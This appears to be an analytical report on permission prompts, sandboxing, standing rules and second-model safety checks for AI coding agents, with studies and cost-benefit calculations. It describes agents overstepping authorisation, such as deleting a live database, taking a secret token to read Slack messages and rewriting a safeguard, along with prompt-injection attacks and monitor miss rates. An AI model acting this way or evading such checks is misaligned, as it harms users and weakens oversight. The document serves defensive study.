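Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that first runs the command in a disposable copy of the project, with no internet access, and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. The system then condenses this record, which is typically long, into a short report. For a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies, it reduced a 165-kilobyte record to a 3.4-kilobyte report, which showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to connect to outside addresses.

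They tested this on tasks where harmful code was hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool. With their system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and the system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. A language model made these decisions, so the test doesn't show how well people would use the report, but it does show that the report contains information missing from the command's text.

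Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea on people. In one of their scenarios, the user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reader knows where the file's contents came from. The researchers tested four prompts, each with 20 readers. The first was the conventional prompt, the second gave exact details, and the third showed a full log, including the user's original instructions. The fourth had the same facts as the log, but began with the user's instructions and summed up the effect just above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

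| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Break-even probability for a 10-hour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1 in 990 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1 in 870 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1 in 630 |
| Same facts, with the effect summed up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1 in 820 |

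Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Also summarizing the effect seems to have reduced harmful approvals further and saved about five seconds, but after adjustment the further reduction could be due to chance. The summary made no difference to violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

The last column, calculated from the rule, is less favorable to the fuller prompts. They catch more harm, but they take so much longer to read that they catch less per second. Compared with the conventional prompt, the best one takes 17 more seconds to read and catches 31 more harmful requests in every 100. If a harmful request would cause a 10-hour loss, the extra reading time is worthwhile only when more than about one prompt in 660 is harmful. For a 1,000-hour loss, the threshold falls to about one in 66,000.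 An agent should therefore save its fullest prompts for the few actions that could do serious damage.

The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests, 17 of 120 with the best prompt and 10 of 120 with the conventional one. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and developers refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as the volunteers, the best prompt would lead them to refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one they stopped. Developers would probably become less suspicious instead, and then they would stop fewer harmful requests.

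### Reversibility, scope and plans

Other ideas come mostly from asking developers what went wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts state whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be. Restoring a deleted file from version history takes a minute, but a change to a live database may be permanent. Such a prompt would give the reader an estimate of H in the rule.

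The same study recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A permission check would not have caught this because the agent was allowed to make those changes. A prompt could reveal the mismatch by showing the original request beside the action. Many developers already consider this, since 67.3% of those surveyed said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task.

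It should also be clear what a refusal means. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". With an ordinary prompt the agent can't tell which, so it may try another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests letting the user choose between these meanings.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 public incidents involving three coding agents. Most often, the user's control had worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. Users usually noticed the problem only after something had changed, and stopping the agent often left the project half-finished. The paper recommends showing where each permission applies, what state the agent left the project in when it stopped, and which version a recovery would restore.

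Grouping steps into a plan gives the developer one larger decision instead of many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more harm by reviewing plans than by reviewing individual steps. A plan also covers only what the agent intends to do, and a prompt injection may arrive after the developer has approved the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end, but their preference doesn't show that they were better protected.

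| Design idea | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Show exact details, the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps | Hossain and colleagues tested it on 80 people, who approved fewer harmful requests |
| Sum up the combined effect | The same study, but the gain over a full log could be chance |
| Run the command in a copy and report what it did | Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it with a model as the judge |
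| Show only the riskier prompts | *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a version on people outside software, with slightly less protection |
| Group steps into a plan | Usage figures and a study of preferences |
| State whether an action can be undone | Proposal from *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Flag departures from the task | Proposal from the same interviews and survey |
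| Show what a permission covers | Proposal from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* |

### Choosing the words

Probabilities of harm make more sense on scanner alerts than on permission prompts. Nobody has published a good figure for permission prompts, and an overall rate such as one in 10,000 would be the same on every prompt, so it wouldn't help developers pick out the dangerous one. Developers would mostly learn from it, correctly, that they can ignore the average prompt. Even when Redmiles and colleagues told people their exact risk, many chose badly. A scanner's maker, however, can count how often developers who saw the same alert found a real problem. A message such as "Developers fixed 7 of the last 10 alerts of this type" would let a reader compare that alert with others.

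The prompt should also describe the specific loss a command could cause, such as 12 changed files with no other copy. "Commands can damage your system" describes the worst case and is true of almost every command. In Herley's account, this is how users come to dismiss expert warnings. The prompt should include the worst case when the particular action makes it possible. If a script is about to read the key to the live customer database, the developer needs to know that, because a rare loss of that size can outweigh all the small ones.

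A warning should also offer an option besides stopping or continuing. A developer who wants to finish the task will tend to approve if the only alternative is to abandon it.

### A permission prompt, rewritten

A typical prompt for the command in Wu, Chen and colleagues' example might look like this:

> **The agent wants to run a command**
>
> `make clean && make`
>
> Commands can harm your computer. Approve only commands you trust.
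>
> Yes | Yes, and don't ask again | No

In the dangerous project, a better version would be:

> **This command would delete your source code**
>
> You asked the agent to remove the old build files and recompile.
>
> `make clean && make` would also delete:
>
> - `src`, the source code, including 12 files with no other copy
> - `.git`, the project's history on this computer
>
> The server has a copy from Tuesday. You could not recover later work.
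>
> We ran the command in a copy of your project, without internet access.
>
> **Delete only `build`** | Show all files | Refuse, and leave `src` and `.git` alone | Delete everything

The heading now names the harm, so a developer who reads nothing else may still stop. What the developer asked for appears beside what the command would do, which makes the mismatch obvious, and the developer can judge roughly what is at stake from the number of files that have no other copy. The highlighted button finishes the task safely. Refusing rules out the result as well as this one command, so the agent shouldn't try to delete the same folders another way. The "Don't ask again" option is gone because the Makefile may change while the command stays the same.

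With the first version, a careful developer has to open the Makefile. If that takes a minute and catches 80% of harmful prompts, and the developer would lose 10 hours to each one missed, then checking saves time on average only when more than one prompt in 480 is harmful. If the second version takes 10 seconds to check and catches the same share, the threshold falls to one in 2,880. These times are guesses, but unless the second prompt is very badly written, reading it will be faster than finding and reading a Makefile.

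In the harmless project, where the command deletes only `build`, the agent shouldn't show a prompt, because the next build will recreate the folder.

The preview can't show what a script would do after downloading something if the copy has no internet access, and a malicious script may do nothing harmful until it detects that it is no longer in a copy. The prompt should state what the preview couldn't check. Hossain and colleagues' monitor treats missing evidence as a separate result for this reason, instead of counting it as safe. It also works from its own record of the agent's actions, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as harmless.

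### Whether better warnings would still fail

People get used to clear warnings too, so good wording can't make up for a high rate of false alarms. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in brain activity as people saw it repeatedly, but a tool that kept changing its colours would still be asking the same pointless question. The rewritten prompt varies because its content does, but if it appeared 50 times a day for harmless deletions, developers would soon stop reading it.

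Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed security warnings. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The evidence is mixed, because the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may click through warnings because they feel more confident in their computers or feel patronised. Designers shouldn't assume that developers will read warnings more carefully than the public does.

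A clear summary can also mislead. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A developer who has learned to rely on the summary will probably approve the seven it missed, perhaps with less thought than before. The researchers recommend linking each statement to the record behind it and testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. Few browser users opened the links to further details, so links alone are unlikely to be enough.

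The harder objection is that harmful prompts are easier to miss when they are rare. If a developer sees two prompts a day and one in 222 is harmful, a harmful one appears about every 111 working days, after some 220 harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary how often harmful requests appear. But rarity matters most when a prompt shows only a command and leaves the developer to spot the danger, which is harder than reading about it. Most people heeded the browsers' malware warnings, although few would have expected one on any given day, because the browser had already found the problem and told them about it.

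## Replacing approval prompts with isolation, standing rules and automated checks

Even a well-written prompt fails if the developer doesn't read it. Three other protections don't need an answer from the developer each time. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, which lowers H, the size of the loss. Standing rules settle some decisions in advance. An automated check has a second model review the agent's actions, which cuts the developer's effort, c, to almost nothing. Isolation and standing rules were already common in April 2026, when Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products had settings that limit an agent's reach and 14 let users write rules.

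### Isolation

Claude Code can isolate the terminal commands it runs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the operating system lets these commands write only inside the project folder, and a separate program passes their network traffic only to sites the developer has approved. The same limits apply to every program that a command starts. Isolation helps with a command like `python3 setup.py`, whose text doesn't show what it will do. If the script is malicious and the developer doesn't notice, it still can't change files outside the project folder or contact an unapproved site.

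If isolation turned every total loss in the reported cases of file damage into a half-hour repair, the estimated average loss would fall from 29 hours to about six. A five-second check that catches half of the harm would then be worthwhile only if more than about one prompt in 2,200 were harmful, compared with one in 10,000 without isolation. This is a generous estimate of the benefit of isolation, since an isolated agent can still delete unsaved work inside the project.

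Isolated commands can also run without approval, because the limits apply either way. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that isolation reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm isolation prevented. With that reduction, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would answer 16, which saves 49 minutes if each prompt takes five seconds to read and 30 seconds to refocus afterward. The remaining prompts deserve more attention because they concern actions that cross the isolation boundary. If one prompt in 10,000 was harmful before and isolation removes only harmless prompts, the rate becomes one in 1,600.

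The default settings leave gaps. Commands can write only to the project folder, but they can read almost the whole disk, including saved keys, unless the developer blocks those folders. Anthropic warns that file and network limits work only together, since an agent with an open network could send the keys elsewhere. Approving a large site such as github.com can also allow data to leak. The agent's own file-editing tools follow the permission settings instead of the isolation limits. If isolation can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, though a setting makes it stop instead. That warning is worth heeding, because a developer who misses it will rely on protection that isn't there.

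Isolation doesn't protect a valuable system if the developer gives the agent access to it. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. Its configuration gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

### What isolation costs

Isolation needs no installation on a Mac. On Linux, the developer has to install two packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, add a system security rule. Most of the work comes after setup. Anthropic calls isolation "high-maintenance" because the developer has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access or the host machine breaks the isolation. Docker, a widely used program for packaging and running software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's isolation at all. When isolation causes a command to fail, the agent may ask to run it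 outside, and the developer has to answer prompts again.

If isolation saves a developer 49 minutes a day, they recover two hours of setup time within three days. If they still watch the agent, they save only seven minutes of reading a day, so recovering the setup time takes about 17 days, plus the time spent fixing whatever isolation breaks.

Isolated agents also do worse work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 terminal tasks, three times each, under increasingly strict limits. At the strictest level, the agents had no administrator rights, could reach only listed sites and could write only to a small area of the disk. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running the models rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. The researchers didn't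 tell the agents about the limits, so each agent discovered them when a command failed. Agents may do better if developers describe the limits in advance.

The full figures for two of the agents show where the losses came from.

| Agent | Limits | Tasks solved | Cost of all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | None | 71.9% | $13.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 |
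| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | Strictest | 53.9% | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | None | 82.0% | $46.20 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | No administrator rights | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | Strictest | 74.9% | $123.49 |

Most of the drop in success came from losing administrator rights. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs without those rights already, so the effect of isolating it is closer to the difference between the second and third levels. Between those levels, Luna's success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points and its cost rose by 8%. Grok's success rate rose slightly, probably by chance, but its cost rose by 51%.

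### Rules written in advance

The software around the model enforces a standing rule, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

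The paper's August 2026 experiment tested whether people who write their own rules are better protected. In it, 113 people supervised an assistant through a scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served the tasks it had been given, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. One group answered every prompt. For a second group, a model filtered out eight harmless prompts. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

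| Who decided | People | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because they sent most decisions back to the participants. The third group faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). The group that answered every prompt approved 40%.

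Some of this gap may come from selection, since people who had written a "never" rule didn't get a prompt and so weren't counted in the 67%. But selection can't explain all of it, because the third group blocked fewer overreaching actions even when blocks by "never" rules are counted. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt they had dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show this.

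The rules group's shortfall was statistically significant against the first group but not against the second, after correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, but the gap was, if anything, larger among the people assigned at random. A bigger limitation is that participants had none of their own money or data at stake. Developers are also more likely than these participants, who did not work in software, to know in advance which actions a task will never need.

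The "never" rules worked every time they applied. Every action involving private information that day was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask".

For developers, rules are most useful for actions with an obvious answer. A rule that the agent may never push changes straight to the main version of the project takes a minute to write and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A rule that always allows a code formatter is just as easy to write. Rules for less clear-cut actions tend to be too broad, like the Python rules many Claude Code users have written. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the automated check in Codex, warns that "broad rules often erase the very boundary" the check is supposed to guard. Claude Code sets such rules aside while auto mode is on. According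 to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a downloaded project's settings file can't switch a session into auto mode or bypass mode, so strangers can't loosen a developer's settings that way.

### How a second model judges an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the second model. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project because the developer can undo those edits through version control. The second model checks everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

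The model that checks the agent's actions receives those actions and the developer's messages, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of anything the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent's explanations can't sway the model towards allowing a bad action and hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

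Its instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a review. It also has to decide whether the developer authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, so the deletion should be blocked. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to step in.

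In March 2026, Anthropic reported that this check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 overreaching ones. A wrong block usually leads to only one retry. With only nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

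In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### The test with ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues tested the same check on this kind of problem in April 2026, and it allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but a colleague has a job with almost the same name. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. 142 of them affected something the user hadn't authorised, and the check allowed 115 of those.

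The 81% and 17% miss rates differ partly because file edits inside the project skip the check. The test kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the lists directly. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions that reached the second model, it still missed 70% of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

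The two sets of cases were also very different. Anthropic's 52 actions came from employees' real sessions, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's and that neither should be used in place of the other.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another reason in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they reran the 128 requests on newer versions of three agents. The checks missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code (80%). But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, one user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should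 delete only the user's own files.

A check cannot apply a rule it was never given. Wang and colleagues use this argument against relying on models alone, but it also applies to human reviewers, unless the reviewer made the request. The 81% therefore measures how badly a check guesses what the user left unsaid, more than how badly it applies a limit it was given.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software it covered. They submitted the same actions again.

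| Agent | Forbidden actions allowed, before | Forbidden actions allowed, after | Permitted actions blocked, before | Permitted actions blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate is 67% here but was 54% earlier because its check's results varied between runs on the same 24 actions. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. That much variation is also a weakness.

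The sentence also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all 128 tasks with it, none attempted a forbidden action. If the sentence takes 10 seconds to type and prevents a mistake that would take an hour to repair, it is worth typing whenever more than one task in 360 would otherwise go wrong. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, and a real user may forget the limit that matters.

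A stronger model was a poor substitute. In Codex and Qwen Code, it missed slightly more forbidden actions. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Sessions from everyday use

For its August article on auto mode, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it, counting harm as serious if it was at least equivalent to deleting records from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of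 the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions overall, and 63 sessions in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their mode, and people working on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, which would put more dangerous work in the manual group. The comparison is mild evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval.

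### Objections to automated checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure their own products, and both want customers to let agents run for longer. Anthropic's 52 cases probably make its check look better than it is, because the collection couldn't include overreaches that nobody noticed. Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attempt prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in bypass mode, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The tests are more informative about OpenAI's check, which Anthropic had no reason to make look good. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time without that check and 5.8% of the time with it.

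Most users already pay little attention to approval prompts, which weakens another objection, that they will stop paying attention once a model does the checking. In Anthropic's study, testers let through 86% of planted commands and the check let through 11%, so with the check an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through. A developer who reads prompts carefully loses more by relying on the check, and Anthropic concedes that for such people it is "arguably a regression".

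People may also be inattentive when the check does ask for help. In the August experiment, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the second group, which approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that had to answer everything. Getting fewer prompts, with a larger share of bad ones, didn't make people more suspicious, though they weren't told why they were seeing these prompts.

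A determined attacker can sometimes get past an automated check. Anthropic's check missed 12% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research devised for Anthropic, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

For this reason it makes sense to combine a check with isolation. In Codex, OpenAI runs most actions inside an isolated area, and the second model reviews only requests to act outside it. OpenAI reports that in its own work in March 2026, the check approved 99.1% of these requests and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about one action in 13 required such a request. If the check wrongly approves one, isolation no longer limits the damage, so the developer still needs to consider what an action could reach outside the isolated area.

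## When ignoring a warning pays and when it does not, in worked cases

When a coding agent asks to run a project's tests, the prompt looks much the same whether the tests will run in a throwaway copy of the project or on a machine with the keys to a live database. The rule for a single warning is to heed it if c < p × d × H × s, where the right-hand side is the average time that heeding the warning saves. Under this rule, the developer should ignore the prompt in the first case and heed it in the second.

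### Tests in a disposable environment

Suppose the agent works in a copy of the project inside a virtual machine that the developer can delete at any time. The machine holds no passwords or keys, and nobody else uses it. The first four inputs are assumptions, though some can be compared with evidence.

- c is 5 seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people took about eight seconds per action.
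- p is 1 in 100,000, which lies between the two limits from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models (1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500,000).
- d is 0.5. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted commands, and players of the browser game caught about 66%.
- H is 1 hour, the time it takes to rebuild the environment and redo some work.
- s is 1, because nobody else has anything to lose.

Reading the prompt takes five seconds and saves 0.018 seconds on average, so ignoring it is sensible. Reading would save more time than it takes only if more than one such prompt in 360 were harmful.

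Herley used a similar calculation to cap the total effort spent on security advice. PayPal's fraud losses came to about $8.8 million a year, or 13 cents for each of its 70 million active users, which is about a minute's pay at the American minimum wage. He concluded that users should spend no more than that minute a year following all their security advice. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day in the disposable environment loses an average of 3.6 seconds a day to harmful actions, so even perfect protection would save only 3.6 seconds a day. Clicking "yes" 100 times takes longer, so the developer should switch the prompts off.

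This answer holds only while the environment is disposable. If a test fails because it can't reach the database, and the developer copies in a file containing the live password, the prompts look the same but the potential harm is much greater.

### The same tests with production credentials

Now suppose the agent can use the password for a company's live database. Some test suites empty their database before they start, so a test command pointed at the wrong database could erase the company's records. Only H changes, from 1 hour to 1,000. The 1,000 hours is also an assumption, but agents have come close to losses on this scale. Anthropic describes an agent that queued deletions on Anthropic's internal systems. The deletions would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors, but the company's automatic check stopped the agent.

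Reading the prompt now saves 18 seconds on average and takes five, so it is worthwhile as long as more than about one prompt in 360,000 is harmful. If reading takes 16 seconds, the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the net gain falls from 13 seconds to two. If reading takes five seconds but the developer catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did, it saves 4.9 seconds, so there is no net gain.

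The best new evidence on p comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each conversation while another model imitated the tools. An automatic monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that was blocking the release of unreviewed code.

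These rates are per task, and a developer's p is per prompt. If each task raises one prompt, and any flagged behaviour is what triggers it, one prompt in 1,600 is harmful. But most of the flagged actions would not lose anyone 1,000 hours. If one in 60 did, the rate for losses of that size would be about 1 in 100,000, the figure assumed here. The one in 60 is a guess, and prompts to run tests are probably safer than average. However, OpenAI's simulation may make the model look safer than it is, because Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which bears directly on this case.

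The calculation so far counts everybody's losses. An employee who would bear 5% of them spends five seconds reading the prompt and personally saves 0.9 seconds. Skipping the prompt is therefore rational for the employee, but it leaves everyone together 13 seconds worse off. The employer can correct this by allowing time for reading prompts, as with code review.

Fatigue also leads developers to ignore warnings. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught about 5% of the planted commands. If a tired developer catches no more than that, reading a prompt saves 1.8 seconds on average even counting the whole loss, which is too little to benefit anyone. Allowing more time doesn't help. Whoever relies on the sixtieth prompt of the day to protect a live database is at fault, and the remedy is to show fewer prompts or take away the database password.

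Some developers already change their behaviour depending on the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) interviews Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who lets Claude Code's automatic check handle most of his work but verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be". Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so the interview doesn't show how common this habit is. Anthropic also advises its users to do this.

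### A review of generated login code

An agent has written the login code for a live service, and a careful review would take 20 minutes. The table gives each input, its basis, and the value at which the review would stop being worthwhile if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Value | Basis | Stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 20 minutes | Assumption: 70 lines at 10 minutes per 35 lines | 96 minutes |
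| p, the chance of a serious flaw | 0.2 | Assumption: below the failure rates in security tests, above those in everyday pull requests | 0.04 |
| d | 0.4 | Assumption: AI reviewers found about half of logic errors, and nobody has a good figure for people | 0.08 |
| H | 20 hours | Assumption: one flaw in 50 leads to a breach that takes up 1,000 hours | 4.2 hours |
| s | 1 | The whole loss, whoever bears it | 0.21 |

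The review saves 96 minutes on average, nearly five times as long as it takes. The value of d is the easiest to doubt. When Bappy and colleagues watched 14 engineers work with an AI assistant, only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out, though the engineers weren't reviewing for security. At that rate, the review still saves 34 minutes. But for an employee who bears 5% of the loss, it saves less than five minutes.

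An AI reviewer makes the first pass quicker. If it finds half of the flaws, spending five minutes on its report saves the developer two hours on average. A one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw remains. If the developer's own reading catches 40% of the remaining flaws, it saves another 48 minutes on average. The flaws that an AI reviewer misses are probably harder for people to find too, so 40% may be too high. At 20%, the reading saves 24 minutes, barely more than it takes.

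If the same code belongs to a private prototype with made-up accounts, a flaw might take six minutes to fix. The 20-minute review then saves about 29 seconds, and it would save only 2.4 minutes even if the code were certain to contain a flaw. The developer should therefore postpone the review until the day the first real user signs up, when it becomes worth doing.

### How wrong p can be

An estimate of p could realistically be wrong by a factor of ten. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models would misbehave in ChatGPT with what happened after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were around tenfold. OpenAI had about 1.3 million conversations to work with, so a developer's own estimate is unlikely to be better.

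| Warning | Time to heed it | Time saved if p is ten times lower | Time saved at the assumed p | Time saved if p is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, disposable environment | 5 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 0.018 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Tests, production credentials | 5 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| The same, for an employee who bears 5% | 5 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 9 seconds |
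| The same, for a tired reader, whole loss | 5 seconds | 0.18 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Login code, live service | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 96 minutes | 8 hours (p cannot exceed 1) |
| Login code, private prototype | 20 minutes | 3 seconds | 29 seconds | 2.4 minutes (p cannot exceed 1) |

Because there is little to lose, a developer can ignore prompts in a disposable environment, and skip the review of a private prototype, even if the estimate of p is much too high or too low. In the disposable environment, heeding a prompt would save less than two seconds even if the estimate were off by a factor of a hundred.

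The advice to read holds only if p is higher than assumed. With production credentials, reading is a waste of time if p is 1 in a million, and nobody can rule that out. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each message leads to about one prompt, the break-even probability of 1 in 360,000 is too small for even OpenAI to detect this way, so neither the developer nor the vendor can show from experience that the prompt is safe to ignore.

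If p for the live login code were ten times lower, it would be 2%, which is close to the rate of suspicious patterns that Kraishan found across all kinds of pull requests by agents. Login code is probably riskier than that. Even at 2%, spending five minutes on an AI reviewer's report saves 12 minutes on average, so the short check is still worthwhile, but the 20-minute review isn't.

A tenfold error in H has the same effect, because the two are multiplied. The answers for production credentials are therefore only as reliable as the guess of 1,000 hours.

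### Measures taken once and measures repeated every day

Herley objected to most security advice because people have to follow it every day to prevent a rare harm. Taking the live password out of the agent's reach is different because the developer mostly does it once. Suppose this takes two hours, and that without it the agent would show 100 prompts a day with the password in reach. The table shows the developer's daily reading time plus the average daily loss that remains.

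| What the developer does | Total per day at the assumed p | Total per day if p is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the password in reach and turns prompts off | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reads every prompt and catches half of the harm | 38 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Reads every prompt while tired and catches 5% | 65 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Removes the password and turns prompts off | 4 seconds | Under a second |

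The 60 minutes are the daily average of a single 1,000-hour loss about every four working years. Compared with leaving the password in reach, removing it makes up for the two hours of setup in two days, or in 20 if p is ten times lower. Removing the password is therefore worthwhile at either value of p, but reading every prompt is worthwhile only at the higher one.

Reading prompts also looks worse once interruptions are counted. When deciding whether the tool should show prompts at all, a developer has to include the time spent refocusing, which may be 50 minutes a day. That would bring the total for a careful reader to 88 minutes, more than the 60 for turning prompts off and accepting the risk. But once a prompt is on the screen, the developer has already been interrupted, and the only question is whether reading it is worth five more seconds. So it can be right to turn prompts off and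 also right to read one that has already appeared.

The main ongoing drawbacks of isolation are the failed commands and higher model bills described earlier. At the assumed p, these would have to amount to nearly 40 minutes a day before reading every prompt became the better choice.

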